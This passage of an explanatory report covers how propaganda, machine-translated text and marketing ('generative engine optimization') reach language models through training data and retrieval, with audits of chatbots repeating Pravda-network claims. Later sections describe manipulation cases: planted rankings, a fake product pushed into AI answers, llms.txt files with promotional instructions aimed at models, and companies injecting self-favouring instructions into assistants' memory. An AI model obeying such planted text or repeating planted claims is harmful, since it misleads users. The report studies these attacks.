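Pravda material could also reach models through Wikipedia. In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish company, reported 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian pages had 922 of these links, Ukrainian pages 580, and English pages 133. Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest site.

An article can link to a propaganda site in a footnote without repeating its propaganda. Many of the Ukrainian pages documented Russian attacks and military losses and described the war as an invasion. DFRLab and CheckFirst sorted the pages by subject but didn't check how many contained false claims. An auditor would need to read the sentence each link supports and check whether that sentence was in the Wikipedia snapshot a developer used.

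### What corpus builders can do about such sites

Developers can keep a known propaganda site out of a chatbot's web searches by blocking its domain. NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which chatbots debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. Corpus builders can block domains too, and Dolma 3's software already blocks addresses known for spam or adult content.

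Lists of news sites are more contentious. NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies since 2023, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026). Sibarium, writing for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. A developer who filters by such ratings gets drawn into disputes like this one. A list limited to documented influence operations is easier to defend, but it needs regular updates, since the known Pravda network grew from five domains to 182 domains and subdomains in a year.

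Brandizzi, who has helped train a multilingual model, advises developers to audit even curated datasets, check languages other than English, and publish their sources and filtering methods. DFRLab recommends checking Common Crawl for such material before training. It thinks smaller developers and those who release their models' weights are most at risk, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it strictly.

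Blocking the Pravda sites would remove only the network's copies and translations. The TASS and RT originals would still be in the crawl unless the corpus builder excluded those sites too.

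## Languages and subjects with little other text

A thousand propaganda articles about the war in Ukraine compete with millions of others, but a thousand articles about one Ukrainian village might be nearly everything the web has on it. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data voids" for such gaps. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines them as search terms for which the relevant data is limited, non-existent or "deeply problematic".

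Their report is about search engines, which put a page first if it is the only match for a query, however bad it is. Training doesn't rank documents, so a document's effect depends partly on how many others on the subject contradict it. A search engine can fill a void once it finds a better page, but in training that page can only fill the void for a later model.

### What 1,000 documents amount to

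If a corpus holds m documents on a subject and someone adds n more, the new documents' share is:

share = n ÷ (n + m)

*Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) gives the shares of 35 languages in Common Crawl's September 2025 archive. The table applies some of these shares to an archive of 2.2 billion pages, about the size of recent archives. Common Crawl doesn't count pages by subject, so the first two rows use invented numbers.

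| Where 1,000 new pages appear | Other pages | Share made up by the new pages |
|---|---|---|
| A major war, in English | 5 million | 0.02% |
| One village in that war, in English | 200 | 83% |
| Russian, all subjects (6.1083% of pages) | 134 million | 0.0007% |
| Icelandic, all subjects (0.0415%) | 913,000 | 0.11% |
| Faroese, all subjects (0.0045%) | 99,000 | 1.0% |
| Greenlandic, all subjects (0.0009%) | 19,800 | 4.8% |

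New pages can make up the largest share of the text when the subject is obscure and the language is small. If one Greenlandic page in a thousand is about fishing quotas, the archive holds about 20 such pages, and adding 1,000 more would make 98% of them new.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers but 0.0127% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report based on Common Crawl's statistics. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers but more than three times Gujarati's share in the table.

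Publishing a large share of the text in a language doesn't give a proportional influence over a model's answers in that language, because models carry some knowledge from one language to another. An answer in Greenlandic about vaccines, for example, can draw on English text. Getting 1,000 pages into one archive is also hard, since it would take about 16 domains at the average of 62 pages per domain.

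### Why two audits of the same propaganda disagree

In March 2025, NewsGuard's Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* on an audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. According to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, the chatbots repeated the false stories 33.55% of the time, refuted them 48.22% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time.

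*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, October 2025) reported much lower figures. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The researchers concluded that the citations came from data voids and that there was little evidence that anyone had "groomed" the models.

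Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. NewsGuard presented each story in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. They took five questions from NewsGuard's report and wrote five about details found only in Pravda stories. The other three covered claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine.

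Differences in scoring explain less of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding scheme, and that it counted answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In its 2024 audit, NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim with a disclaimer, but not those that debunked it outright. Answers with disclaimers made up 29 of the 181 it counted, and excluding them would lower the 2024 figure from 31.75% to 26.7%. A similar correction to the 2025 figure would still leave it far above 5%.

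The newer study collected 416 answers, but its evidence for data voids is weaker than that sample size would normally provide. Each chatbot answered each question eight times, usually in much the same way, so the effective sample is closer to the 52 combinations of question and chatbot. All 34 citations came from five of these combinations, four of them involving Copilot. None came from the three widely debunked claims, which fits the theory, but those claims account for only 12 combinations. Of the other 40, one in eight produced a citation. If the debunked claims had the same chance, there would still be about a 20% probability that none of their 12 combinations produced one.

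Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link as evidence. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site. The false claims in the other 17 answers may have come from other websites or from training, or the models may have invented them. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out invention, but they think it unlikely because several chatbots made the same errors and none made up web addresses.

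Neither audit can show what the models learned in training, so neither demonstrates "grooming" if the term means changing a model's weights. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot answer with or without searching the web, and Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". If "grooming" also covers getting pages into search results, the two explanations are compatible, because the network publishes the Pravda pages and a void explains why a chatbot picks one. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets voids, since it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that republishes so indiscriminately will fill some voids even without targeting them.

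Voids can also close between audits. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest by Alena Radina (UTS, 2025). ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both NewsGuard claims she tried and linked to fact-checkers.

### The audits of 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, which NewsGuard supplied. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each story, and NewsGuard put the questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR published its scoring rules, which addresses part of the earlier criticism. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

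The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). The Ukrainian news report *Дослідження* (InternetUA, 2026) gives the results.

The Global Disinformation Index assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), it tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims it chose because they had little or no mainstream coverage.

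| Audit | Claims tested | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Stories from the Pravda network | About 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Mixed, some widely debunked | 416 | 5% supported it |
| NPR | Recent state-backed stories | 180 | About 75% debunked it |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | About 17% supported it, 52% rebutted it |
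| GDI | Claims in known data voids | 256 | About 70% repeated it, often with a warning |

GDI's high figure fits the data-void explanation, but GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer included a warning that the claim was unverified. Among the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, which is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. GDI also did not test any well-covered claims for comparison.

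One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not, and only Russian state-aligned sites reported that it had. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

Blocking known sites may not be enough. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. About as many answers agreed with the claim as before (10 and 13 out of 34), although the sample is too small to rule out a benefit. Sites not on the list may have carried the same claims.

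Other tests found few direct citations of the Pravda network. The German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, which named Pravda as a source in two cases, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

Most of these audits measure retrieval. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) notes that a model has to search for events that happened after its training ended. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language that comes closer to testing what models learned in training, because they had to answer without web search. The benchmark tested 60 models on 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives in English, Estonian and Russian. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models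 scored highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third. The ranking doesn't separate the effect of the training corpus from that of post-training, which also teaches models how to handle false claims.

### A lot of text, but little independent text

A language can have many web pages and still lack independent accounts of a subject. NPR describes a Nature study in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom.

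*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, similarly argues that Russian-language pages on some subjects disproportionately give the state's view because Russian law suppresses alternatives. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian text by topic and excluded the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions. They also cite NewsGuard's 33% as a reason for filtering. That figure comes from chatbots that could search the web, so it is weak evidence about training data, but the argument about censorship doesn't depend on it.

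The language of the question also matters, though not always in the expected direction. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open models that different developers had adapted from the same base model for different language communities. When questioned in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Adapting a model to a community therefore doesn't guarantee that its answers will reflect that community's view of a war.

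### How small languages lose good text

Language shares as small as Greenlandic's are uncertain. Common Crawl labels pages with a program called CLD2, which recognises 160 languages, and counts each page under its main language. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news media, ran CLD2 on two years of speech from the Russian channel Russia 1. Although 98.57% of the words were Russian, CLD2 reported 139 languages. If CLD2 made this kind of error on one page in 200,000 in an archive of 2.2 billion, 11,000 pages would be mislabelled as Greenlandic, more than half of the 19,800 in the table. CLD2 can also label Greenlandic pages as another language.

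Filters cause further losses, partly because most of the well-known ones were designed for English. *DCAD-2000* (2025) shows that the average number of words per document varies widely between languages, so a minimum length that suits one can remove good pages in another. FineWeb2 deals with this by setting separate thresholds for over a thousand languages, while *DCAD-2000* looks for documents that are unusual compared with the rest of the data. But if most of a language's web pages are bad machine translations, good human writing could look unusual.

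Some text arrives damaged. *MADLAD 400*, a multilingual corpus, found unwanted spaces after the virama, a mark that many South and Southeast Asian scripts use to join consonants, and removed them with a correction step. Burmese needed another repair because most Burmese websites before 2019 used Zawgyi, a font whose text has to be converted to the modern standard. A builder who skips these repairs may discard well-written pages or train on garbled ones.

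Machine translation also adds a lot of poor text to the web in small languages. In 2024, Brian Thompson and colleagues examined 6.4 billion web sentences that had at least one translation elsewhere on the web, and found that 57% of them existed in three or more languages. Sentences translated into many languages tended to be worse translations and to come from low-quality English pages, which suggests that site owners had translated them automatically. Such text made up a larger share of the web in languages with little other writing.

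Greenlandic Wikipedia is one example. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who had taken over managing it about four years earlier, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its some 1,500 articles. Many contributors appeared to have pasted in machine translations. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted most of the articles and later asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

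Those 1,500 articles would equal about 8% of the Greenlandic pages in the table, and builders often treat Wikipedia as a trusted source. The damage can grow, because developers train translation software on the bad articles and people use the software to write more of them. This can happen without a propagandist, and an edition without fluent editors has nobody to notice the errors.

### Filling the gaps with good text

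Common Crawl asks speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites for its crawler. According to Vaughan, 67 people made 266 contributions between October 2024 and September 2025, adding over 4,700 addresses. If each address led to a new domain and the crawler took the average 62 pages from it, the archive would gain about 290,000 pages. That is a tiny number compared with the archive's 2.2 billion pages, but almost 15 times the number it has in Greenlandic. The actual gain could be much smaller, because Vaughan counts the addresses rather than the pages captured from them.

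Better language identification would help builders keep those pages. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduces a 109-language test set made with language communities and open-source groups. Developers can use it to find the languages their software confuses.

Speakers of Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland with a few hundred speakers, have built a Wikipedia with more than 6,000 articles. Judah reports that a fluent speaker has checked every one. The edition shows that a very small community can produce reliable text, but it doesn't show whether models trained on that text use the language better.

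The evidence that honest text changes chatbots' answers is stronger for retrieval. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in five months. Some chatbots gave correct answers within days, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving wrong ones. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR of cases where the only article debunking a claim was in Turkish and a chatbot found and used it. One good page can therefore supply a missing answer even to people who can't read the page.

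According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false claims once the articles are in the training data. Wack also found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A fact-checker with time for one article may therefore do more good by checking a claim that nobody has examined than one that dozens of newspapers have already debunked.

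## Commercial writing aimed at AI answers

A hotel chain or software company that wants chatbots to recommend it can now buy a service usually called generative engine optimization (GEO), and sometimes answer engine optimization or AI optimization. Sellers rewrite a client's pages, arrange mentions on other sites, and sell software that sends questions to chatbots and counts how often a brand appears in the answers.

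Generative engine optimization (GEO) grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of raising a page's rank in search results through its wording and the links to it. Search engines send users to websites, so SEO firms could measure their work in visitors. People who ask a chatbot often read the answer without visiting a website, so GEO firms promise mentions and citations instead.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

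*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) gave the trade its name and its most quoted number, a gain in visibility of up to 40%. The team collected 10,000 queries and the text of the top five Google results for each. GPT-3.5 wrote an answer from the five pages and cited them. For a test set of 1,000 queries, the team then had a language model rewrite one of the pages in nine ways and compared the answers.

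The main score counts the words in sentences that cite a page, giving more weight to sentences near the start of the answer. The scores of the five pages add up to 100.

| Change to the page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 |
| Wording made more fluent | 24.7 |
| Sources cited | 24.6 |
| Search keywords added | 17.7 |

The rise from 19.3 to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%, means that a page the model had already received took up more of the answer. It doesn't show that more people saw the page or that a search engine was more likely to find it.

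Pages also gain visibility at each other's expense. When the team added citations to all five pages at once, visibility rose by 115.1% for the page that Google had ranked fifth and fell by 30.3% for the top page. The added material did not have to be true. In one example, the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about robots and jobs without giving a source, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

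Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the rewrites on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, where adding quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that this test had 200 examples and that the team uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them on the web.

### What later tests found

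Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested similar rewrites on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering both product recommendations and ordinary questions. They measured how much earlier a model cited a page after the rewrite. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain, and all three involved recommending retail products or video games rather than answering questions. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain.

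The order in which the model received the pages affected citations far more than rewriting did. In the retail test, putting a page first moved its citation up by 2.77 places on average, compared with 0.36 for the best rewrite. Ordinary SEO, which tries to improve a page's position in search results, may therefore still help a page more than GEO. The gains from rewriting also shrank towards zero as more competing pages were rewritten with the same method.

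Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2023 results to the choice of measure, since a model can write more about a page without citing it earlier. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the 2023 score also gave weight to position, and it rose for eight of the nine methods. The two studies also used different models and documents.

Both studies handed the model a fixed set of pages, which *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes as the standard way to compare GEO methods. Martinez explains what this leaves out by splitting a page's chance of being cited into three parts:

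P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

In one study in his survey, ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8% of trials. If it searches 42% of the time, retrieves a certain page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page half the time when it retrieves it, the chance of a citation is 0.42 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 2.1%. (The 10% and the half are invented.) If a rewrite of the page raises the citation rate after retrieval to 60% but lowers the retrieval rate to 8%, the chance drops to 2.0%. A test with fixed pages would still count the rewrite as a success, because it measures only the citation rate after retrieval.

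Something similar happened in SAGEO Arena, a test environment with 171,003 documents that included the search step. Rewriting a page's body made it about 9% less likely to be among the top 20 results, and final citations fell by about 6%.

For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues published real web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six pages about the same product, one original and five rewritten with different GEO methods, and the team asked chatbots to rank them. The page rewritten with CORE, a method that revises text according to how a model has ranked it, came first for 76.3% of brands in ChatGPT, 67.5% in Grok and 66.3% in Gemini, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

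This effect is large, but it is weaker evidence about the live web than the title suggests. The team gave the chatbots the pages' addresses, so the chatbots didn't have to find the pages themselves. Some of the team had also created CORE and tuned its text using ChatGPT's rankings. The order of the addresses made a large difference too. In Gemini, with equal prices, CORE won for 82.5% of brands when the team shuffled the addresses but for only 23.8% and 28.8% in two fixed orders. Claude, which read the same text without web access, ranked CORE's versions lowest on average and most often chose the original.

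Few studies measure the effect on visits. In one that Martinez describes, total visits from ChatGPT to a website with some optimized pages grew 5.7-fold. But visits to the unchanged pages also grew 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT. The researchers estimated that the changes multiplied visits by 1.82, although a stricter check couldn't rule out chance. None of the 45 studies showed a lasting effect on whether a page gets found across several AI services.

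### Claims about training

All these experiments concern retrieval, which can change an answer within days. Training can change an answer only when a new model comes out, roughly 7 to 31 months later on the earlier estimate. If a GEO firm reports better results a few weeks after rewriting a site, those results almost certainly reflect retrieval.

The industry nevertheless makes claims about training. Common Crawl, which wants site owners to let its crawler in, has told marketers that being in training data is becoming as vital as search rankings once were.

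The best causal evidence for this claim comes from Graf and colleagues, who used repeated, one-sided passages to plant brand preferences in small models. Most of those preferences disappeared after instruction tuning, and a company's website is a much weaker intervention than those passages.

A study of 112 startups in Martinez's survey suggests a more modest benefit. ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the startups' products when the researchers named them, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to general requests for a product of that type. For Perplexity, the figures were 94.3% and 8.29%. Recognizing a product was clearly not enough for either system to recommend it. Training on a company's pages could plausibly help a model recognize its name, although a web search could do the same.

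The wider research on training gives reasonable support to the claim that published text can teach a model facts about a company, but not yet to the claim that the text will make a commercial model recommend the company.

### Centrality as a ranking signal

Some marketers think harmonic centrality connects the two. This link-based score helps determine how many of a domain's pages Common Crawl captures. It is free to look up and resembles the authority scores that SEO firms already sell.

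Burns, who works for Common Crawl and also in search optimization at the software company Intuit, gives Common Crawl's own account in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (2026). He confirms that the crawler uses the score to guide its choices, and says that a higher score leads to more frequent crawling, which leads to more appearances in the archives and then a larger presence in training data. The early part of this sequence is sound, but filters and duplicate removal later determine what remains. Even if a corpus contains many pages from a domain, a model may not cite any of them.

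Domains with high scores, such as Wikipedia and YouTube, are also among those that chatbots cite most. Burns thinks the main reason is probably that they are genuine authorities. He considers good performance in live search a confirmed factor but heavy representation in training data only a possible one.

A correlation between centrality and citations can't distinguish between these explanations, because links also affect search rankings. Suppose chatbots cite 40% of the pages among Google's top results and 5% of other pages, regardless of centrality. Suppose also that 50% of pages on high-centrality domains reach the top results, compared with 10% of pages elsewhere. Chatbots would then cite 22.5% of the pages on high-centrality domains (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%) and 8.5% of the others (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%). Centrality would strongly predict citations even though it had no effect of its own.

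These numbers are invented, but search position does seem to matter. Burns quotes a marketing agency's preliminary figures, in which chatbots cited the top Google result 46–48% of the time and the tenth about 20% of the time.

Reddit blocks Common Crawl's crawler. Yet in one vendor's count of 680 million citations, quoted in *The Hidden Authority Signal* (Yesilyurt, 2026), Reddit was the most cited source for both Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Recent Reddit posts must have reached those answers through something other than new Common Crawl archives, such as live search or Reddit's agreement with Google.

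Blocking would also allow a better test of whether centrality works through Common Crawl and training. A site that blocks the crawler keeps much of its centrality because other sites still link to it. If centrality did work this way, sites that had blocked the crawler for years should do worse in AI answers than open sites with the same centrality and Google positions. Researchers would need to test models trained well after the blocks began, with web search switched off.

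Yesilyurt, a search consultant who built a lookup tool for the scores, is inconsistent about what they mean. His article says nobody knows whether they have any predictive value of their own, then ends by calling the rank "one of the cleaner predictors of AI citations". In an interview later that month, BuzzStream's *What Does Common Crawl Mean for AI Citations?*, he recommended using the scores only to compare a site with its competitors and asked marketers not to treat them as a direct ranking signal. He also said nobody knew whether current models still use Common Crawl. OpenAI has since confirmed that GPT-6 Astra does, which shows that text can reach a model this way but doesn't show that the scores predict anything.

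The list itself gives reason for caution. In Yesilyurt's figures for late 2025, googleapis.com ranked second in the world and googletagmanager.com fifth, although both supply code to other sites and have almost nothing for a chatbot to quote.

### What is in llms.txt files

Another popular product is the llms.txt file, which gives language models a short guide to a website. Jeremy Howard, a language-model researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. A file should contain a title, a summary and a list of important pages, each with a note on what it covers.

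Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined what site owners put in these files. The crawler requested llms.txt or its longer variant at more than 6.5 million addresses. Of the addresses where it requested the standard file, 11.72% returned text. After discarding empty responses, the team had 584,107 files across both kinds.

| Feature | Share of files |
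|---|---|
| Produced from a template | 68.3% |
| Produced by the website builder Wix | 41.3% |
| Title, summary and sections of links all present | 49.9% |
| Notes explaining any of the links | 32.9% |
| No links at all | 22.6% |
| Rules about crawling, copyright or other uses | 6.6% |
| An advert for a domain that is for sale | 2.5% |

Most of these files therefore reflect a software company's default settings more than a publisher's view of which pages matter. The adverts for unused domains all passed the study's structural tests without containing any useful links, which shows how few requirements the format has.

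Some owners mistake the file for robots.txt. The team found 32 files that listed Common Crawl's crawler as not allowed, but none of the 31 sites whose robots.txt it could check blocked the crawler there. These owners may believe they have opted out of training when they haven't.

A few files contain text meant to influence the reader. The team counted 3,793 with mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and 102 with promotional instructions, such as always recommending the company's product. Ten matched patterns for more serious attempts to take control of a model, but only four were genuine, and they were jokes or security tests. The team searched for specific phrases, so it would have missed instructions worded differently.

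There is little sign that AI systems read llms.txt files. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026), written for the SEO software company Ahrefs, reports that 28% of the 137,000 domains in its data had one, and that 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. Its adoption figure is much higher than Common Crawl's, probably because Ahrefs' customers are not typical site owners. Adoption is still growing. PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* (2026) cites tracking by another vendor, Originality.ai, that found 4,088 files in June 2025 and 36,120 in May 2026 among more than 3 million websites.

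The summary itself might help if a model received it. Two of the three significant gains that Puerto and colleagues found came from placing a summary inspired by llms.txt at the top of a product description. But the researchers gave the model the summary directly, whereas a separate file has to be fetched first.

Common Crawl has released the whole collection as a public dataset, so the files are now easier to get for training than most web text. But they would probably make poor training material. The two most common templates, both from Wix, account for about 30% of the files, according to Common Crawl's full report of the study, *What is actually inside llms.txt*. Much of the rest consists of lists of links, which quality filters tend to remove.

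### Planted rankings and fake reviews

Burns quotes data from a marketing agency in which comparison lists, such as "the ten best accounting programs", made up 32.5% of chatbots' citations. If that figure is roughly right, a company has a reason to publish such a list and put itself at the top.

In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a single web page can influence AI answers. He published a page on his own website that falsely ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. The subject was a data void, meaning no other page covered it, whereas a ranking of banks or mattresses would compete with far more pages. Google and OpenAI told the BBC that they were working to counter such manipulation.

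In March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme reported on Chinese firms that sell GEO services built on mass-produced promotional articles. In its demonstration, AI assistants recommended a smart wristband that didn't exist. The recommendations appeared within hours, much too soon to have resulted from training.

Academic experiments had already found the same weakness. In one that Martinez summarizes, researchers raised the rate at which AI systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. That February, Microsoft's security researchers reported a different kind of abuse, having found more than 50 attempts by 31 companies over 60 days to add instructions favouring themselves to what AI assistants remember about a user. Such an instruction could affect later answers without changing the model's weights or any search result. Microsoft said it had added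 protections to its assistant, Copilot.

Some GEO methods come close to faking evidence. Kong and colleagues had each method rewrite seven customer reviews per product while keeping the reviewers' names and ratings. This was harmless because the customers were invented, but a shop that did it to real reviews would be attributing statements to customers who never made them. The method that adds statistics also gave all 80 products numbers that their specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". When the team moved descriptions with unsupported numbers to the bottom of the rankings, this method never came first again. A search company would find that harder because it seldom has a reliable specification to check against.

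Existing consumer law covers much of this without mentioning GEO. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews, including machine-written ones. It also bars companies from presenting a review site they control as independent, which would apply to some planted rankings. Britain has banned fake reviews since April 2025, and its competition regulator can fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide turnover. China's revised law on unfair competition, in force since October 2025, prohibits firms from organizing fake reviews for others. A company that openly ranks its own product first on its own blog probably breaks none of these rules if it doesn't invent facts.

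Martinez describes a technical defence that compares retrieved documents with one another and has cut the success of some attacks by up to 80%. But he warns that a strict filter against promotional text could also penalize small firms that are simply describing what they sell.

These measures mostly protect search results and shoppers. A search company can remove a fake ranking from its results within days, but any copy that Common Crawl has captured stays in the archive. The usual quality filters would probably not reject a clear, well-organized comparison of ten products.
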